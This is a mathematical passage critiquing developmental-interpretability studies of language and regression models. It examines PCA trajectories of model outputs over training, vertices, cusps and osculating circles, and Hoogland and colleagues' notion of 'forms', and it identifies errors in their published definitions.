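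They considered whether smoothing could produce false features. Their main safeguard was to interpret only features that appeared in every pair of components at the same time. This is a reasonable defence against accidental wiggles, but it protects less against rounding and delay, because the same kernel smooths every score.

Carroll and colleagues used a fixed smoothing width of 20 and printed the raw curves next to the smoothed ones, so readers can check the effect of the smoothing. When checkpoints are unevenly spaced, a fixed number of them covers very different lengths of training. If the width of 20 counts checkpoints, it covers 20 steps at the beginning and nearly 2,000 near the end.

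### How many components to keep

Adding a component does not change the earlier ones, so the number to keep depends mostly on what people can visualise. Hoogland and colleagues built their curves from three components. Carroll and colleagues showed two in their main figure, which together explained only 27.5 per cent of the variance, partly because they analysed many training runs at once. When they extended the analysis to four, one model's curve made a sharp turn in the plot of PC2 against PC4 that was more noticeable than in the main figure. Looking at a few extra components takes almost no extra work, but each one adds more plots in which a striking shape could appear by chance.

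### Settings and cost

The main settings of the two studies were as follows.

| | Language model, Hoogland and colleagues | Regression model, Hoogland and colleagues | Regression models, Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe inputs | 10,000 positions, each in a different text | 1,024 sequences | 512 sequences with one shared rule |
| Recorded outputs | One logit per position | All 80 outputs per sequence | 16 predictions per sequence |
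| Checkpoint spacing | Every 10 steps | Every 100 steps | Every 100 steps, plus a logarithmic series |
| Smoothing width | 50 to 160 | 15 to 60 | 20 |
| Components | 3 | 3 | 2, extended to 4 |
| Batch size in training | 100 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Learning rate | Constant at 0.001 | Rises to 0.003 by halfway, then falls | Rises to 0.003 over the first third, then constant |
| Weight decay | 0.05 | None | None |
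| Training cost per run | About 6 GPU-hours | 1 to 5 TPU-hours | 3 to 4 TPU-hours |

In the smaller regression model, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, peaked at step 250,000. None of the special points that Hoogland and colleagues marked on that model's curve is close to this step.

Neither study separately reports the compute used for essential dynamics, but a rough estimate is possible for the language model. Running 10,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through 5,000 checkpoints means processing about 51 billion tokens. Training used only 5 billion, although each took about three times as much compute because training also requires calculating how to adjust the weights. Recording the outputs would therefore take around 20 GPU-hours, more than three times as long as training the model. Using every tenth checkpoint would cut this to about two GPU-hours. The decomposition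 itself takes little compute, since the whole matrix is only about 200 megabytes. The 5,000 saved copies of the weights take up far more space, roughly 67 gigabytes at the usual precision.

By comparison, Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 GPU-hours to estimate the local learning coefficient over the same model's training. Essential dynamics takes less compute, and it is easy to reduce this further by using fewer checkpoints or probe inputs.

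The code is also public, in the repository *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* from Timaeus, the research organisation where Hoogland and Wang work. The repository contains the data behind the figures and the configuration files for the training runs. It also points to downloadable checkpoints of the main language model, so anyone can redo that model's projection with probabilities instead of logits, or with a different smoothing width, without retraining it.

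## Turning points, vertices and cusps of the projected curve

Once the scores are smoothed, each pair of components gives a plane curve. Hoogland and colleagues looked in these curves for vertices, where the curve moves for a while as if orbiting a fixed point, and cusps, where it stops and turns back.

Although cusps are the more obvious thing to look for, Hoogland and colleagues gave vertices a larger role because they doubted that neural networks fit a standard model of development. In that model, a system slides downhill on a landscape, slows almost to a halt near a flat spot, and then moves on towards the next one. Each halt separates two stages, so one could find the stages just by looking for cusps, where the velocity falls to zero. But the test loss of Hoogland and colleagues' language model has no clear plateaus, and they never saw a trajectory stop in all directions at once.

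### Velocity, curvature and the osculating circle

In one plane, the curve is $\gamma(t) = (x(t), y(t))$, where $x$ and $y$ are the smoothed scores on two components and $t$ is training time. Its velocity is $\gamma' = (x', y')$, the rate at which the two scores are changing. Curvature measures how much the direction of motion turns per unit of distance travelled:

$$\kappa = \frac{x'y'' - y'x''}{(x'^2 + y'^2)^{3/2}} .$$

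A straight line has curvature 0, and a circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$, with a sign that depends on whether the curve turns left or right. Curvature doesn't depend on speed, so a network that followed the same path twice as fast would have the same curvature at each point.

At each point where the curvature $\kappa$ isn't zero, one circle, the osculating circle, fits the curve better than any other. It touches the curve at that point, has radius $1/|\kappa|$, and has its centre on the inner side of the bend.

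The parabola $\gamma(t) = (t, 1-t^2)$ is an arch with its tip at $(0,1)$. The formula gives $|\kappa| = 2/(1+4t^2)^{3/2}$. At the tip the curvature is 2, so the osculating circle has radius 1/2 and centre $(0, \tfrac12)$. Further down the arch, at $(1,0)$, the radius is about 5.6.

### Order of contact and vertices

To measure how well a circle fits, choose a centre $Q$ and follow the squared distance $F(t) = \|\gamma(t) - Q\|^2$. If the curve were a perfect circle around $Q$, this would be constant. The order of contact at a time $t_0$ is $k$ if the first $k-1$ derivatives of $F$ are zero there and the $k$th is not. (Many textbooks use a count that is one lower.) The first three derivatives are

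$$\begin{aligned}
F' &= 2(\gamma - Q)\cdot\gamma' \\
F'' &= 2\big(\|\gamma'\|^2 + (\gamma - Q)\cdot\gamma''\big) \\
F''' &= 2\big(3\gamma'\cdot\gamma'' + (\gamma - Q)\cdot\gamma'''\big).
\end{aligned}$$

If $F'=0$, $Q$ lies on the line perpendicular to the velocity. If $F''=0$ as well, $Q$ is the centre of the osculating circle. These two conditions determine both coordinates of $Q$, so $F'''$ is also zero only at special moments, the vertices, where the osculating circle has contact of order 4 or more.

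For the parabola and the centre $Q = (0,\tfrac12)$,

$$F(t) = t^2 + \big(\tfrac12 - t^2\big)^2 = \tfrac14 + t^4 .$$

At $t=0$ the first three derivatives are zero and the fourth is 24, so the tip is a vertex. Hoogland and colleagues use the same example, but a few lines later they misprint the centre as $(0,1)$, which is the tip itself. The squared distance from the tip is $t^2+t^4$, so the contact is only of order 2.

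At an ordinary point such as $(1,0)$, the parabola crosses its osculating circle. The circle's centre is $(-4, -\tfrac52)$, and with $t = 1+u$ the squared distance from that centre to the parabola is $31.25 + 4u^3 + u^4$, so the contact is of order 3. At the tip, the parabola stays outside its osculating circle but close to it. Between $t=-0.3$ and $t=0.3$, the parabola turns through about 72 degrees around the circle's centre, $(0,\tfrac12)$, while its distance from that point changes by less than 2 per cent, so "orbit" is a fair word for this motion.

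Where a curve is moving and has nonzero curvature, a vertex is a point where the curvature has stopped changing, usually at a maximum or a minimum. It can therefore be a flat point as well as a sharp bend. An ellipse has four vertices, two at its pointed ends and two where it is flattest, and every smooth closed curve that doesn't cross itself has at least four. A training curve isn't closed, but it normally has a flatter vertex between two tight bends in the same direction. Vertices are common, even in random walks, so a single one is weak evidence of a change in learning.

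### Finding vertices with the evolute

The centres of all the osculating circles form a second curve, the evolute. For the parabola it is

$$E(t) = \big(-4t^3,\; \tfrac12 - 3t^2\big).$$

At $t=0$ the evolute stops and turns back, which leaves a cusp at $(0,\tfrac12)$ pointing up at the parabola's tip.

This happens at vertices in general. Let $s$ be distance along the curve, $T$ the unit vector in the direction of motion, $N$ the unit vector at right angles to it, and $R = 1/\kappa$. The centre of the osculating circle is $E = \gamma + RN$. As $s$ increases, $\gamma$ changes at the rate $T$ and $N$ changes at the rate $-\kappa T$, so

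$$\frac{dE}{ds} = T - R\kappa T + \frac{dR}{ds}N = \frac{dR}{ds}N .$$

The first two terms cancel because $R\kappa = 1$. The centre of curvature therefore moves only while the radius is changing, and it stops at a vertex. If the radius shrinks and then grows, the centre moves towards the curve and back, leaving a cusp in the evolute that points at the bend. At the flattest point of a curve, the cusp points away from the curve.

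Hoogland and colleagues drew the osculating circles in grey and the evolute in black. Near a vertex, the circles hardly change from one checkpoint to the next, so they overlap to form a dark ring. Except for one vertex near its start, the analysis leaves out the language model's final stage, about two-thirds of training, so the list of vertices does not cover the whole curve.

The procedure also needs a lot of smoothing, because the cusps of the evolute depend on third derivatives of the scores. If the errors at different checkpoints are independent, halving the width of the smoothing kernel raises the error in a smoothed score by about 40 per cent and multiplies the error in its third derivative by about eleven.

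### Cusps, and a mistake in the published condition

At a cusp, both scores stop changing at the same moment and the motion reverses. The standard example is $(t^2, t^3)$, where the point comes in from the right, stops at the origin at $t=0$, and leaves towards the right.

A cusp is a limiting case of a vertex. Adding a small drift to the example gives $(t^2, t^3 + \varepsilon t)$ with $\varepsilon > 0$. Its velocity is never zero, and at $t=0$ it has a vertex whose osculating circle has radius $\varepsilon^2/2$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the circle shrinks to a point and the vertex becomes a cusp.

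Hoogland and colleagues also use this relationship, but they state its condition incorrectly. Their Lemma B.3 says that a curve has contact of order 4 with the squared distance from its own point $\gamma(t_0)$ if and only if $\gamma'(t_0)$ and $\gamma''(t_0)$ are both zero. They also define a cusp by these two equations. The standard cusp is a counterexample, because its squared distance from the origin is $t^4 + t^6$, which gives contact of order 4, but its second derivative there is $(2,0)$.

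More generally, if the velocity is zero at $t_0$, then

$$\|\gamma(t_0+u) - \gamma(t_0)\|^2 = \tfrac14\|\gamma''(t_0)\|^2u^4 + \dots$$

Zero velocity is therefore enough for contact of order at least 4. If the second derivative is also zero, the order is at least 6. The printed condition is sufficient for contact of order at least 4 but not necessary.

The proof has an indexing error. Contact of order 4 gives three equations, for $i = 0, 1, 2$, but Hoogland and colleagues use those for $i = 1, 2, 3$. The equation for $i = 3$, $4\gamma'\cdot\gamma''' + 3\|\gamma''\|^2 = 0$, forces the second derivative to be zero and is a condition for contact of order 5.

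Their definition also includes curves with no sharp point. The curve $(t^3, t^6)$ satisfies both equations at $t=0$, but its path is the parabola $y = x^2$, and the motion along it stops momentarily at the bottom.

The mistake has little effect on their results. In the plots, they looked for sharp points where the direction of the curve jumps, and ordinary cusps fit that description. Their later arguments require only contact of order 4, which ordinary cusps also have.

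### What a cusp means for the model

A cusp in one plane means that the model has stopped moving along that plane's two components, though it may still be moving along others. Consider the space curve $(t^2, t^3, t)$, which never stops because its third coordinate changes at a constant rate. At $t=0$, the plot of the first coordinate against the second has a cusp, and the plot of the first against the third is a parabola with a vertex. The plot of the second against the third has an inflection point there, where the curvature is zero, so it has neither a vertex nor a cusp.

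Hoogland and colleagues found something similar in their regression model around step 34,500, where the curve has a cusp in the plane of PC1 and PC2 and vertices in the two planes that include PC3. The scores on PC1 and PC2 were both near a turning point, but the score on PC3 was still changing, so the cusp does not mean that the network had stopped learning.

Exact cusps should be rare, since both plotted scores have to stop changing at the same instant. If one stops slightly before the other, the plot shows a tight bend or a tiny loop instead.

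A turning point of a single score is a much weaker condition, requiring only that the score change from rising to falling, or the reverse. The table compares it with a vertex and a cusp.

| Feature | What happens | If the two axes rotate | If one axis stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning point of one score | One score reaches a maximum or minimum | Usually moves to another time | Stays at the same time |
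| Vertex | The curvature stops changing | Stays at the same time | Usually moves to another time |
| Cusp | Both scores stop and the motion reverses | Stays at the same time | Stays at the same time |

Rotation matters in practice because components with similar variances can mix when someone repeats the analysis. Stretching matters because some software has an option, called whitening, that rescales all components to the same variance. A circle has the same curvature everywhere, but stretching it gives an ellipse, which curves most at its two ends. Two researchers who scale the same scores differently could therefore find vertices at different training steps.

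Even a plain turning point can be informative when compared with something independent. In Carroll and colleagues' regression networks, the turning points of the PC2 score coincide with the minima of a separately computed curve, which they use to define a critical time for each network.

### When a smooth bend looks sharp

Checkpoints give only separate points along the curve, and with too few of them a smooth bend looks like a corner. A simple way to measure this is the turning angle. If $z_i$ is the position of checkpoint $i$ in the plane and $\delta_i = z_i - z_{i-1}$, the turning angle at that checkpoint is

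$$\theta_i = \arccos\frac{\delta_i\cdot\delta_{i+1}}{\|\delta_i\|\,\|\delta_{i+1}\|} .$$

*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) uses turning angles to compare a two-stage training run, which starts with demonstrations and continues with reinforcement learning, with a run that combines the two. The combined run makes only small turns through most of training, while a single peak accounts for the largest part of the two-stage run's total turning.

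This measure needs no smoothing or derivatives, but it depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. The next table gives the turning angle at $t=0$ for the parabola and the standard cusp, with checkpoints at $-h$, $0$ and $h$.

| Spacing $h$ | Vertex of $(t, 1-t^2)$ | Cusp of $(t^2, t^3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 90° |
| 0.5 | 53° | 127° |
| 0.25 | 28° | 152° |
| 0.1 | 11° | 169° |

A vertex and a cusp are indistinguishable at the widest checkpoint spacing. As the checkpoints get closer together, the turning angle falls towards zero at a vertex and rises towards 180 degrees at a cusp. A corner that stays near 90 degrees however closely the checkpoints are spaced is neither, and could be produced by an abrupt switch of training method.

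Hoogland and colleagues attribute the sharp pivot in Olsson and colleagues' plots to widely spaced checkpoints. In their own language model, they found a smooth vertex in the plane of PC1 and PC2 at about step 7,000, and they take it to be the same feature. Their explanation is plausible for the full-scale models, which have very few checkpoints around the pivot.

The explanation is less convincing for Olsson and colleagues' small models. These have about 40 checkpoints in the window where induction heads form, yet Olsson and colleagues describe the change in many of these models as discontinuous, and say it is clearest in the projected curves and the in-context learning score. Besides the checkpoint spacing, Hoogland and colleagues also changed the network and the text, recorded logits instead of losses, and smoothed the scores, which rounds off corners by itself.

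The timing doesn't quite match either. Olsson and colleagues' pivot falls in the same window in which induction heads form, but the vertex at step 7,000 comes about 1,500 steps before the stage in which Hoogland and colleagues' model starts to form them. The pivot and the vertex may therefore be different events. One could test this directly by keeping only one of Hoogland and colleagues' checkpoints for every 50 million tokens, the spacing in the small models, and seeing whether their smooth vertex turns into a sharp pivot.

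### Vertices made by smoothing

Smoothing can turn a corner into a vertex. If a point moves in a straight line, makes a right-angled turn and continues at the same speed, smoothing with a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$ produces a rounded bend with a vertex in the middle. The osculating circle there has a radius of about 0.89 times the distance the point travels in $\sigma$ checkpoints, so its size depends only on the speed and the kernel. Repeating the analysis with several kernel widths would show whether a bend is an artifact of smoothing. If the radius doubles whenever $\sigma$ doubles, the smoothing created the roundness, whereas if the radius settles at a fixed value as $\sigma$ shrinks, the unsmoothed curve is also rounded there.

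Hoogland and colleagues interpret only features that appear in every plane, but this rule would not exclude such a corner. A corner in function space appears in almost every plane, and the kernel rounds it into a vertex in each. One unstable checkpoint could also leave a smooth bump in every plane. The three planes are not independent checks, because they are built from only three scores, each of which appears in two planes.

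The rule can also reject something real, such as the cusp of $(t^2, t^3, t)$, because one of the three planes shows only an S-shaped bend. Hoogland and colleagues say only that they have no method for arguing that such a feature is meaningful, not that it is meaningless. As a further check, they plot how far the network's raw outputs are from the point that the curve seems to circle, without smoothing these distances, and look for a flat stretch.

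## Points in function space that the trajectory circles

If the trajectory has a vertex in all three planes at the same training step, the centres of the three osculating circles may be projections of a single point. For example, centres at (99, −5) in the plane of PC1 and PC2, (99, 14) in the plane of PC1 and PC3, and (−5, 14) in the plane of PC2 and PC3 are all projections of (99, −5, 14), and the network appears to be moving around that point in function space. Hoogland and colleagues call such a point, together with the step at which the network circles it, a form. A cusp in one of the planes can take the place of a vertex, with the sharp point itself as the centre.

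Like a checkpoint's record, a form is a list of outputs on the probe inputs. But no network has to produce those outputs, and the training run may only pass the form at a distance. The form potential is the squared distance from the outputs $f_t$ at step $t$ to the form $f^*_\alpha$:

$$E_\alpha(t) = \|f_t - f^*_\alpha\|^2 .$$

A form is a point in function space that the trajectory circles. The network's distance from a form should stay nearly constant while the network circles it, so a graph of that distance over training should have a flat bottom. The period with the flat bottom is the form's range of influence. Hoogland and colleagues found two forms in their language model and four in one run of their regression model.

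| Model | Step | Coordinates on PCs 1, 2 and 3 | Range of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7,000 | 99, −5, 14 | 6,500 to 10,000 |
| Language | 17,700 | −21, 33, 30 | 17,500 to 25,000 |
| Regression | 2,500 | Not listed | 1,800 to 2,600 |
| Regression | 34,500 | 343, −65, 45 | 30,000 to 40,000 |
| Regression | 106,100 | 61, 38, 21 | 90,000 to 125,000 |
| Regression | 168,900 | −54, 63, 0 | 150,000 to 190,000 |

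They do not interpret any of the regression forms, and they give no rule for where a range of influence begins and ends. Some ranges are very lopsided. The one for the language model's second form starts 200 steps before the vertex and ends 7,300 steps after it.

### Waddington's valleys and Thom's critical points

The idea comes from developmental biology. Conrad Waddington proposed the developmental landscape in 1940 and elaborated it in a 1957 book. In it, a ball representing a cell rolls down a hillside through branching valleys that lead to different cell types. If something pushes the ball up the side of a deep valley, it rolls back and continues downhill, much as an embryo can return to normal development after a disturbance. The landscape was a metaphor, and *Global View of Bionetwork Dynamics* (2009) reports no known case of a developmental landscape that corresponds directly to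 dynamical data.

There is some mathematics behind the metaphor. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ describe the state of a cell, *A geometrical perspective on development* (2023) uses a theorem by Smale to write the cell's motion as

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\sum_j g_{ij}(x)\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_j} .$$

Here $V$ is the height of the landscape, and the metric $g$ sets how readily the cell moves in each direction. The cell's route therefore depends on both the landscape and the metric.

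The metric matters a lot for a network's outputs. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the weights move down the slope of the loss, while the outputs follow $df/dt = -K\,\nabla_f \ell$, where $\ell$ is the loss and the matrix $K$ depends on how strongly each weight affects each output. If the loss were the squared error on the probe inputs and $K$ acted on all outputs alike, the outputs would travel in a straight line to the right answers. In this simple setting, every bend in the curve occurs because some outputs are easier to change than others.

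The mathematician René Thom explained biological shapes through critical points, where a potential has zero slope in every direction. Valley bottoms and mountain passes, or saddles, are examples. When outside conditions change, a valley bottom can merge with a saddle and vanish, and a system resting there moves to another valley. *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics* (2021) analyses where this happens in models of gene regulation. The mergers occur along fold curves in the space of conditions, which can have cusps.

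For the potential $V(x) = \tfrac14x^4 + \tfrac12ax^2 + bx$, the folds lie on the curve $(a,b) = (-3x^2, 2x^3)$, which has a sharp point at the origin. This point has the same shape as a cusp in a training curve but a different meaning, because $a$ and $b$ are external conditions, not the system's position over time.

Thom used "form" for critical points, but Hoogland and colleagues use it more broadly, and the link to Thom's theory is loose. In Thom's theory a system can change suddenly because its potential has changed, whereas the loss function in their experiments stays the same throughout training. They say relating their approach to the theory used in biology is beyond the scope of their paper.

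### Training from one critical point to the next

The most direct way to apply these ideas to training is the standard model of development, which treats each near-halt at a critical point of the loss as a boundary between stages. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solved the equations for a transformer that learns this way. It has one layer and one attention head, omits the softmax step of ordinary attention, and learns in-context linear regression.

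They assume that the weights line up with the principal components of the input distribution. The network then learns to use each of these directions separately. If $a_\alpha$ is the strength with which it uses direction $\alpha$,

$$\tau_\alpha\frac{da_\alpha}{dt} = 2a_\alpha\,(1 - s^\infty_\alpha a_\alpha), \qquad \tau_\alpha = \frac{1}{\eta P s_\alpha^2} .$$

In these formulas $s_\alpha$ is the variance of the inputs along the direction, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $P$ is the number of tasks. The constant $s^\infty_\alpha$ also depends on the number of examples in the context and is close to $s_\alpha$ when there are many.

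The solution is a logistic curve, along which $a_\alpha$ grows slowly near zero, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its final value of $1/s^\infty_\alpha$. Zero and the final value are both resting points of the equation, so every combination of learned and unlearned directions is a critical point of the loss. With ten directions, there are 1,024 combinations. All combinations except the fully learned one are unstable.

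Suppose the context is long and there are just two directions, with variances 1 and ½ and starting strengths of 0.001. The network half learns the first direction after about 3.5$\tau$, where $\tau$ is that direction's time unit, and the second after about 15.2$\tau$. In between, it slows in function space to about 1 per cent of its top speed, and the loss curve has a plateau. In a plot of the network's outputs, the path runs along one direction, almost stops at a corner and then continues along the other. Mainali and Teixeira found that their formula for the loss closely matched simulated training, including the plateaus and the steep drops between them.

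The smooth loss curve that makes Hoogland and colleagues doubt this picture rules out long pauses near critical points, but it doesn't rule out learning one component at a time. In the solvable model, plateaus appear only if the variances are well separated and the starting strengths are small. When many variances are similar, the periods of growth overlap and the loss falls smoothly, even though the network still learns each direction separately.

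Their alternative is that a network reaches critical points only for part of the data. Its predictions on some inputs may have settled while its predictions on others are still improving. The whole network would then never stop changing, but the settled part could affect the trajectory, and a form is meant to be that effect.

### A heuristic that is quick to learn

Hoogland and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. On a subset $J$ of the inputs there is a heuristic $f^*_\alpha$, a rule that isn't the best possible but is easy to learn. Write $f^*$ for the correct outputs and $f_w$ for the outputs of a network with weights $w$. With squared error, the gradient of the loss splits into three parts:

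$$\nabla_w \ell = \nabla_w E_\alpha + \nabla_w S_\alpha + R ,$$

where

$$E_\alpha = \sum_{x\in J}\|f_w(x)-f^*_\alpha(x)\|^2, \qquad S_\alpha = \sum_{x\notin J}\|f_w(x)-f^*(x)\|^2 .$$

The first part pulls the network towards the heuristic on $J$, and the second pulls it towards the right answers everywhere else. The remainder $R$ comes from the difference between the heuristic and the right answers on $J$. $R$ is assumed to be much smaller than the first part, since the heuristic is easier to learn than the corrections to it.

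They also assume that the network learns the heuristic quickly and everything else slowly. At some step $t_0$, $E_\alpha$ reaches its minimum while $S_\alpha$ is still falling. The total loss therefore keeps falling, and the network doesn't pass near a critical point of the loss.

But a form requires more than a minimum of $E_\alpha$. Near an ordinary minimum, $E_\alpha$ grows like $(t-t_0)^2$, whereas contact of order 4 requires it to grow like $(t-t_0)^4$ or more slowly. Hoogland and colleagues assume this extra flatness, so the toy model shows that a heuristic is compatible with a form but not that it produces one.

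A simple version of their explanation produces an ordinary minimum. Let $J$ contain two outputs that should both end at 1. The network learns the first at rate 1 and the second at rate 0.01, so their values at time $t$ are $1-e^{-t}$ and $1-e^{-0.01t}$. The heuristic is 1 on the first output and 0 on the second.

| Time | Quick output | Slow output | $E_\alpha$ | Total loss on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
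| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.400 | 0.14 |

The potential falls to a minimum near time 4 and then rises while the total loss keeps falling, as Hoogland and colleagues describe. It stays below 1 per cent of its starting value from about time 2.3 to time 10.5, which would look like a flat bottom on an ordinary plot, but the minimum is quadratic. The trajectory heads towards the heuristic at $(1,0)$, turns just before reaching it and leaves for $(1,1)$, so it does not circle the heuristic. The heuristic is on the outside of this bend, whereas the centre of an osculating circle is always on the inside. If a network approaches a heuristic and then turns away, the centre of the osculating circle can therefore be a poor guide to what the heuristic was.

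The assumption about $R$ also gets worse as training goes on. The pull towards the heuristic shrinks as the outputs on $J$ approach it, but the pull towards the correct answers may not shrink. In the example, the two pulls are equal at about time 2.3, before the potential reaches its minimum. The approximation can remain valid only if the other inputs keep the network some distance from the heuristic.

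In the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues present the toy model as some evidence that a network in training can sit at a critical point of a potential other than the loss. In the later version, they omit forms and leave the question of such a potential to future work.

### What the language model's two forms contained

A form contains a number for each recorded output, so one can read it like a set of predictions. Hoogland and colleagues standardized the 10,000 numbers in each of the language model's forms, then looked at the text positions with the most extreme values.

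In Form 1, at step 7,000, the extreme values separated the ends of words from the middles. Many of the large positive values occurred where the next token begins with a space and so starts a new word, while many of the large negative values occurred where the next token continues a word, such as the "it" that completes "portrait". Hoogland and colleagues used one standard deviation as the cut-off for their examples and plotted the share of next tokens that begin with a space at various distances from the mean. They summarise the form as a heuristic for keeping words short, but acknowledge that the division is coarse and that a finer analysis might find more structure.

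This pattern probably reflects PC1 more than anything specific to step 7,000. The form's coordinates are 99, −5 and 14, so PC1 makes up 98 per cent of its squared length. Any point far out along PC1 would give nearly the same list of extreme positions. Hoogland and colleagues' plots show the same pattern for PC1 itself, so the finding is useful for interpreting PC1 but doesn't depend on there being a form.

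Form 2, at step 17,700, mixes the components more evenly, with PC2 making up 45 per cent of its squared length, PC3 37 per cent and PC1 18 per cent. Its extreme values often fell on what Hoogland and colleagues call induction patterns, the repeated pairs of tokens that induction heads complete. The two occurrences of the pair were 56 tokens apart in one example, from a passage about a mission to Europa, and 32 tokens apart in another, about a diving expedition. Form 2 comes shortly after the model's induction heads develop, which is consistent with its extreme values falling on induction patterns.

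For this form they used a cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations and counted the patterns within various distances. Values beyond the negative cut-off also included induction patterns, but in the first five examples both tokens of the pair were the Unicode replacement character, which usually marks damaged text. The positive side is therefore the better evidence for a link with induction heads.

Even there, an induction pattern is not always evidence of induction. Common pairs such as "of the" appear many times in a long text, so a model that knows only bigrams can give their second token a high logit without looking back. Hoogland and colleagues compared Form 2 with the overall frequency of induction patterns, PC2 and the network at step 17,700. The pattern distinguished Form 2 from PC2. A further test could use repeated pairs of random tokens, which bigram statistics cannot predict.

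They picked a different cut-off by hand for each form, and both forms come from a single training run. They did not check how often ordinary points elsewhere in the essential subspace would have an equally tidy interpretation. That could happen fairly often, since there are so few coordinates and so many properties of text to look for.

### Every moment has a sphere

Hoogland and colleagues give two definitions of a form that are not equivalent. The formal one requires the trajectory to have contact of order 4 with the squared distance from a point in the essential subspace. This works well in a plane, where only vertices have such contact, but in three dimensions almost every point of a smooth curve has it.

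To see why, let $Q$ be the proposed centre and $d = \gamma - Q$ the displacement from it to the curve. Contact of order at least 4 means

$$\begin{aligned}
d\cdot\gamma' &= 0,\\
d\cdot\gamma'' &= -\|\gamma'\|^2,\\
d\cdot\gamma''' &= -3\,\gamma'\cdot\gamma'' .
\end{aligned}$$

These are three linear equations for the three coordinates of $Q$. They have exactly one solution unless the vectors $\gamma'$, $\gamma''$ and $\gamma'''$ lie in one plane, which on a typical curve happens only at isolated moments. The solution is the centre of the osculating sphere, the sphere that best fits the curve at that point.

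The twisted cubic $(t, t^2, t^3)$ is a standard example. At $t=0$ it bends most tightly, and the centre is $(0, \tfrac12, 0)$. Nothing special happens at $t=1$, but there is a centre there as well, at $(20, -25, 12)$. With $t = 1+u$, the squared distance from this centre to the curve is

$$1158 + 16u^4 + 6u^5 + u^6 ,$$

so the contact is of order 4. The same calculation works at every other $t$. Under the formal definition, then, a training run would have a form at almost every step, each with its own centre and its own flat-bottomed potential.

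The problem comes from using 4, the special order in the plane, with three components. A sphere's centre has one more coordinate than a circle's, so order 4 is ordinary and order 5 is special. With four components, the special order would be 6.

### Compatible centres require a complete stop

The practical definition, which Hoogland and colleagues applied to their plots, has the opposite problem. It requires a vertex or cusp in every pair of components, with centres that all come from one point, and a trajectory can meet these conditions exactly only if it stops.

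Let $d_k = \gamma_k - q_k$ be the difference between the score on component $k$ and the form's coordinate on it. In the plane of components $i$ and $j$, the line from the centre to the curve is at right angles to the velocity, so

$$d_i\gamma_i' + d_j\gamma_j' = 0 .$$

This holds for all three pairs. If three numbers add to zero in every pair, each of them is zero, and so $d_k\gamma_k' = 0$ for each component. The next condition for an osculating circle works in the same way and gives

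$$(\gamma_k')^2 + d_k\gamma_k'' = 0 .$$

The first result implies that either $\gamma_k'$ or $d_k$ is zero. If $d_k$ is zero, the second equation becomes $(\gamma_k')^2=0$, so the velocity is also zero. All three scores must therefore stop changing at the same moment. This argument doesn't depend on the vertices, because it uses only the fact that the centres of the osculating circles agree.

Hoogland and colleagues derive both equations but do not combine them. At an exact form, the trajectory would halt completely within the essential subspace. They never observed such a halt, and it is the feature of the standard model that forms were meant to replace.

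The observed forms are therefore approximate, and the mismatch between the centres can be large. On the curve $(t, t^2, 2t^2)$, for example, the first score rises steadily while the other two reverse direction at $t=0$. The centre is then at $(0,\tfrac12)$ in the plane of the first two scores and at $(0,\tfrac14)$ in the plane of the first and third. In the plane of the second and third, the motion reverses at the origin, so the origin counts as the centre. The second coordinate of the form would have to be both ½ and 0, and the third both ¼ and 0. These differences equal the radii of the circles in the first two planes.

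The regression form at step 34,500, which has a single cusp, has a similar arrangement. Its centres can nearly agree only if the circles in the other two planes are small.

### The published numerical check

Hoogland and colleagues tested one consequence of their definition. The equation $d_k\gamma_k' = 0$ implies that each score should either have a turning point at the form or equal the form's coordinate. They set aside the scores with turning points near the form and compared the other six with the form's coordinates.

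| Model | Step | Component | Score | Form's coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 34,500 | PC3 | 45 | 45 |
| Regression | 106,100 | PC1 | 64 | 61 |
| Regression | 168,900 | PC2 | 68 | 63 |
| Language | 7,000 | PC1 | 109 | 99 |
| Language | 17,700 | PC1 | −31 | −21 |
| Language | 17,700 | PC2 | 33 | 33 |

The numbers are fairly close. The two largest differences are both 10, about 8 per cent of the distance between the language model's two forms along PC1, which is 120. Hoogland and colleagues did not set a tolerance in advance, so it is hard to say how large a difference would have been evidence against a form.

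The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because much of it follows from the geometry of osculating circles. If one score is changing while the other is at a turning point, the velocity in their plane points along the changing score's component. The centre lies at right angles to the velocity from the current point, so its coordinate on that component must equal the changing score's current value. The comparison shows that Hoogland and colleagues located the centres reasonably well, but it provides little evidence about whether the centres in different planes agree.

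They did not test the second equation, $(\gamma_k')^2 + d_k\gamma_k''=0$, which is harder to satisfy. It fails exactly where the first equation works best in the table, because when a score equals the form's coordinate while still changing, the left side is only $(\gamma_k')^2$, which is greater than zero.

Their other evidence is the flat bottoms of the form potentials. These potentials use the unsmoothed outputs, though the position of each form still comes from the smoothed curve. But flat bottoms are easy to get. The twisted cubic has one for every moment, and the example with the quick and slow outputs has a bottom that only looks flat.

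A form lies in the essential subspace, so its squared distance from a checkpoint in the whole function space is the squared distance within the subspace plus the squared distance from the checkpoint to the subspace. The second part includes all the variance outside the first three components, which is more than a fifth of the total in both models. If this part changes during training, it can tilt a flat bottom or make a sloping one look flat. Plotting the two parts separately would show whether this happens.

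### Requirements for a usable criterion

Raising the required order of contact to 5 would make forms rare again, but researchers would then need a fourth derivative of the scores, which is even noisier than the third. The criterion would also exclude the tightest bend of the twisted cubic, where the contact is exactly of order 4.

It would be better to measure directly how much the trajectory behaves like an orbit. For a given stretch of training, one could find the centre whose distance to the trajectory varies least, then report that variation and the angle through which the trajectory turns around the centre. The angle matters because distance also stays nearly constant along a short arc of a very large circle. Between $t=0.5$ and $t=1.5$, for example, the twisted cubic's squared distance from $(20,-25,12)$ changes by only about 0.1 per cent, but the curve turns through less than 7 degrees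 around that point. That is too little to call an orbit, unlike the 72-degree turn at the tip of the parabola.

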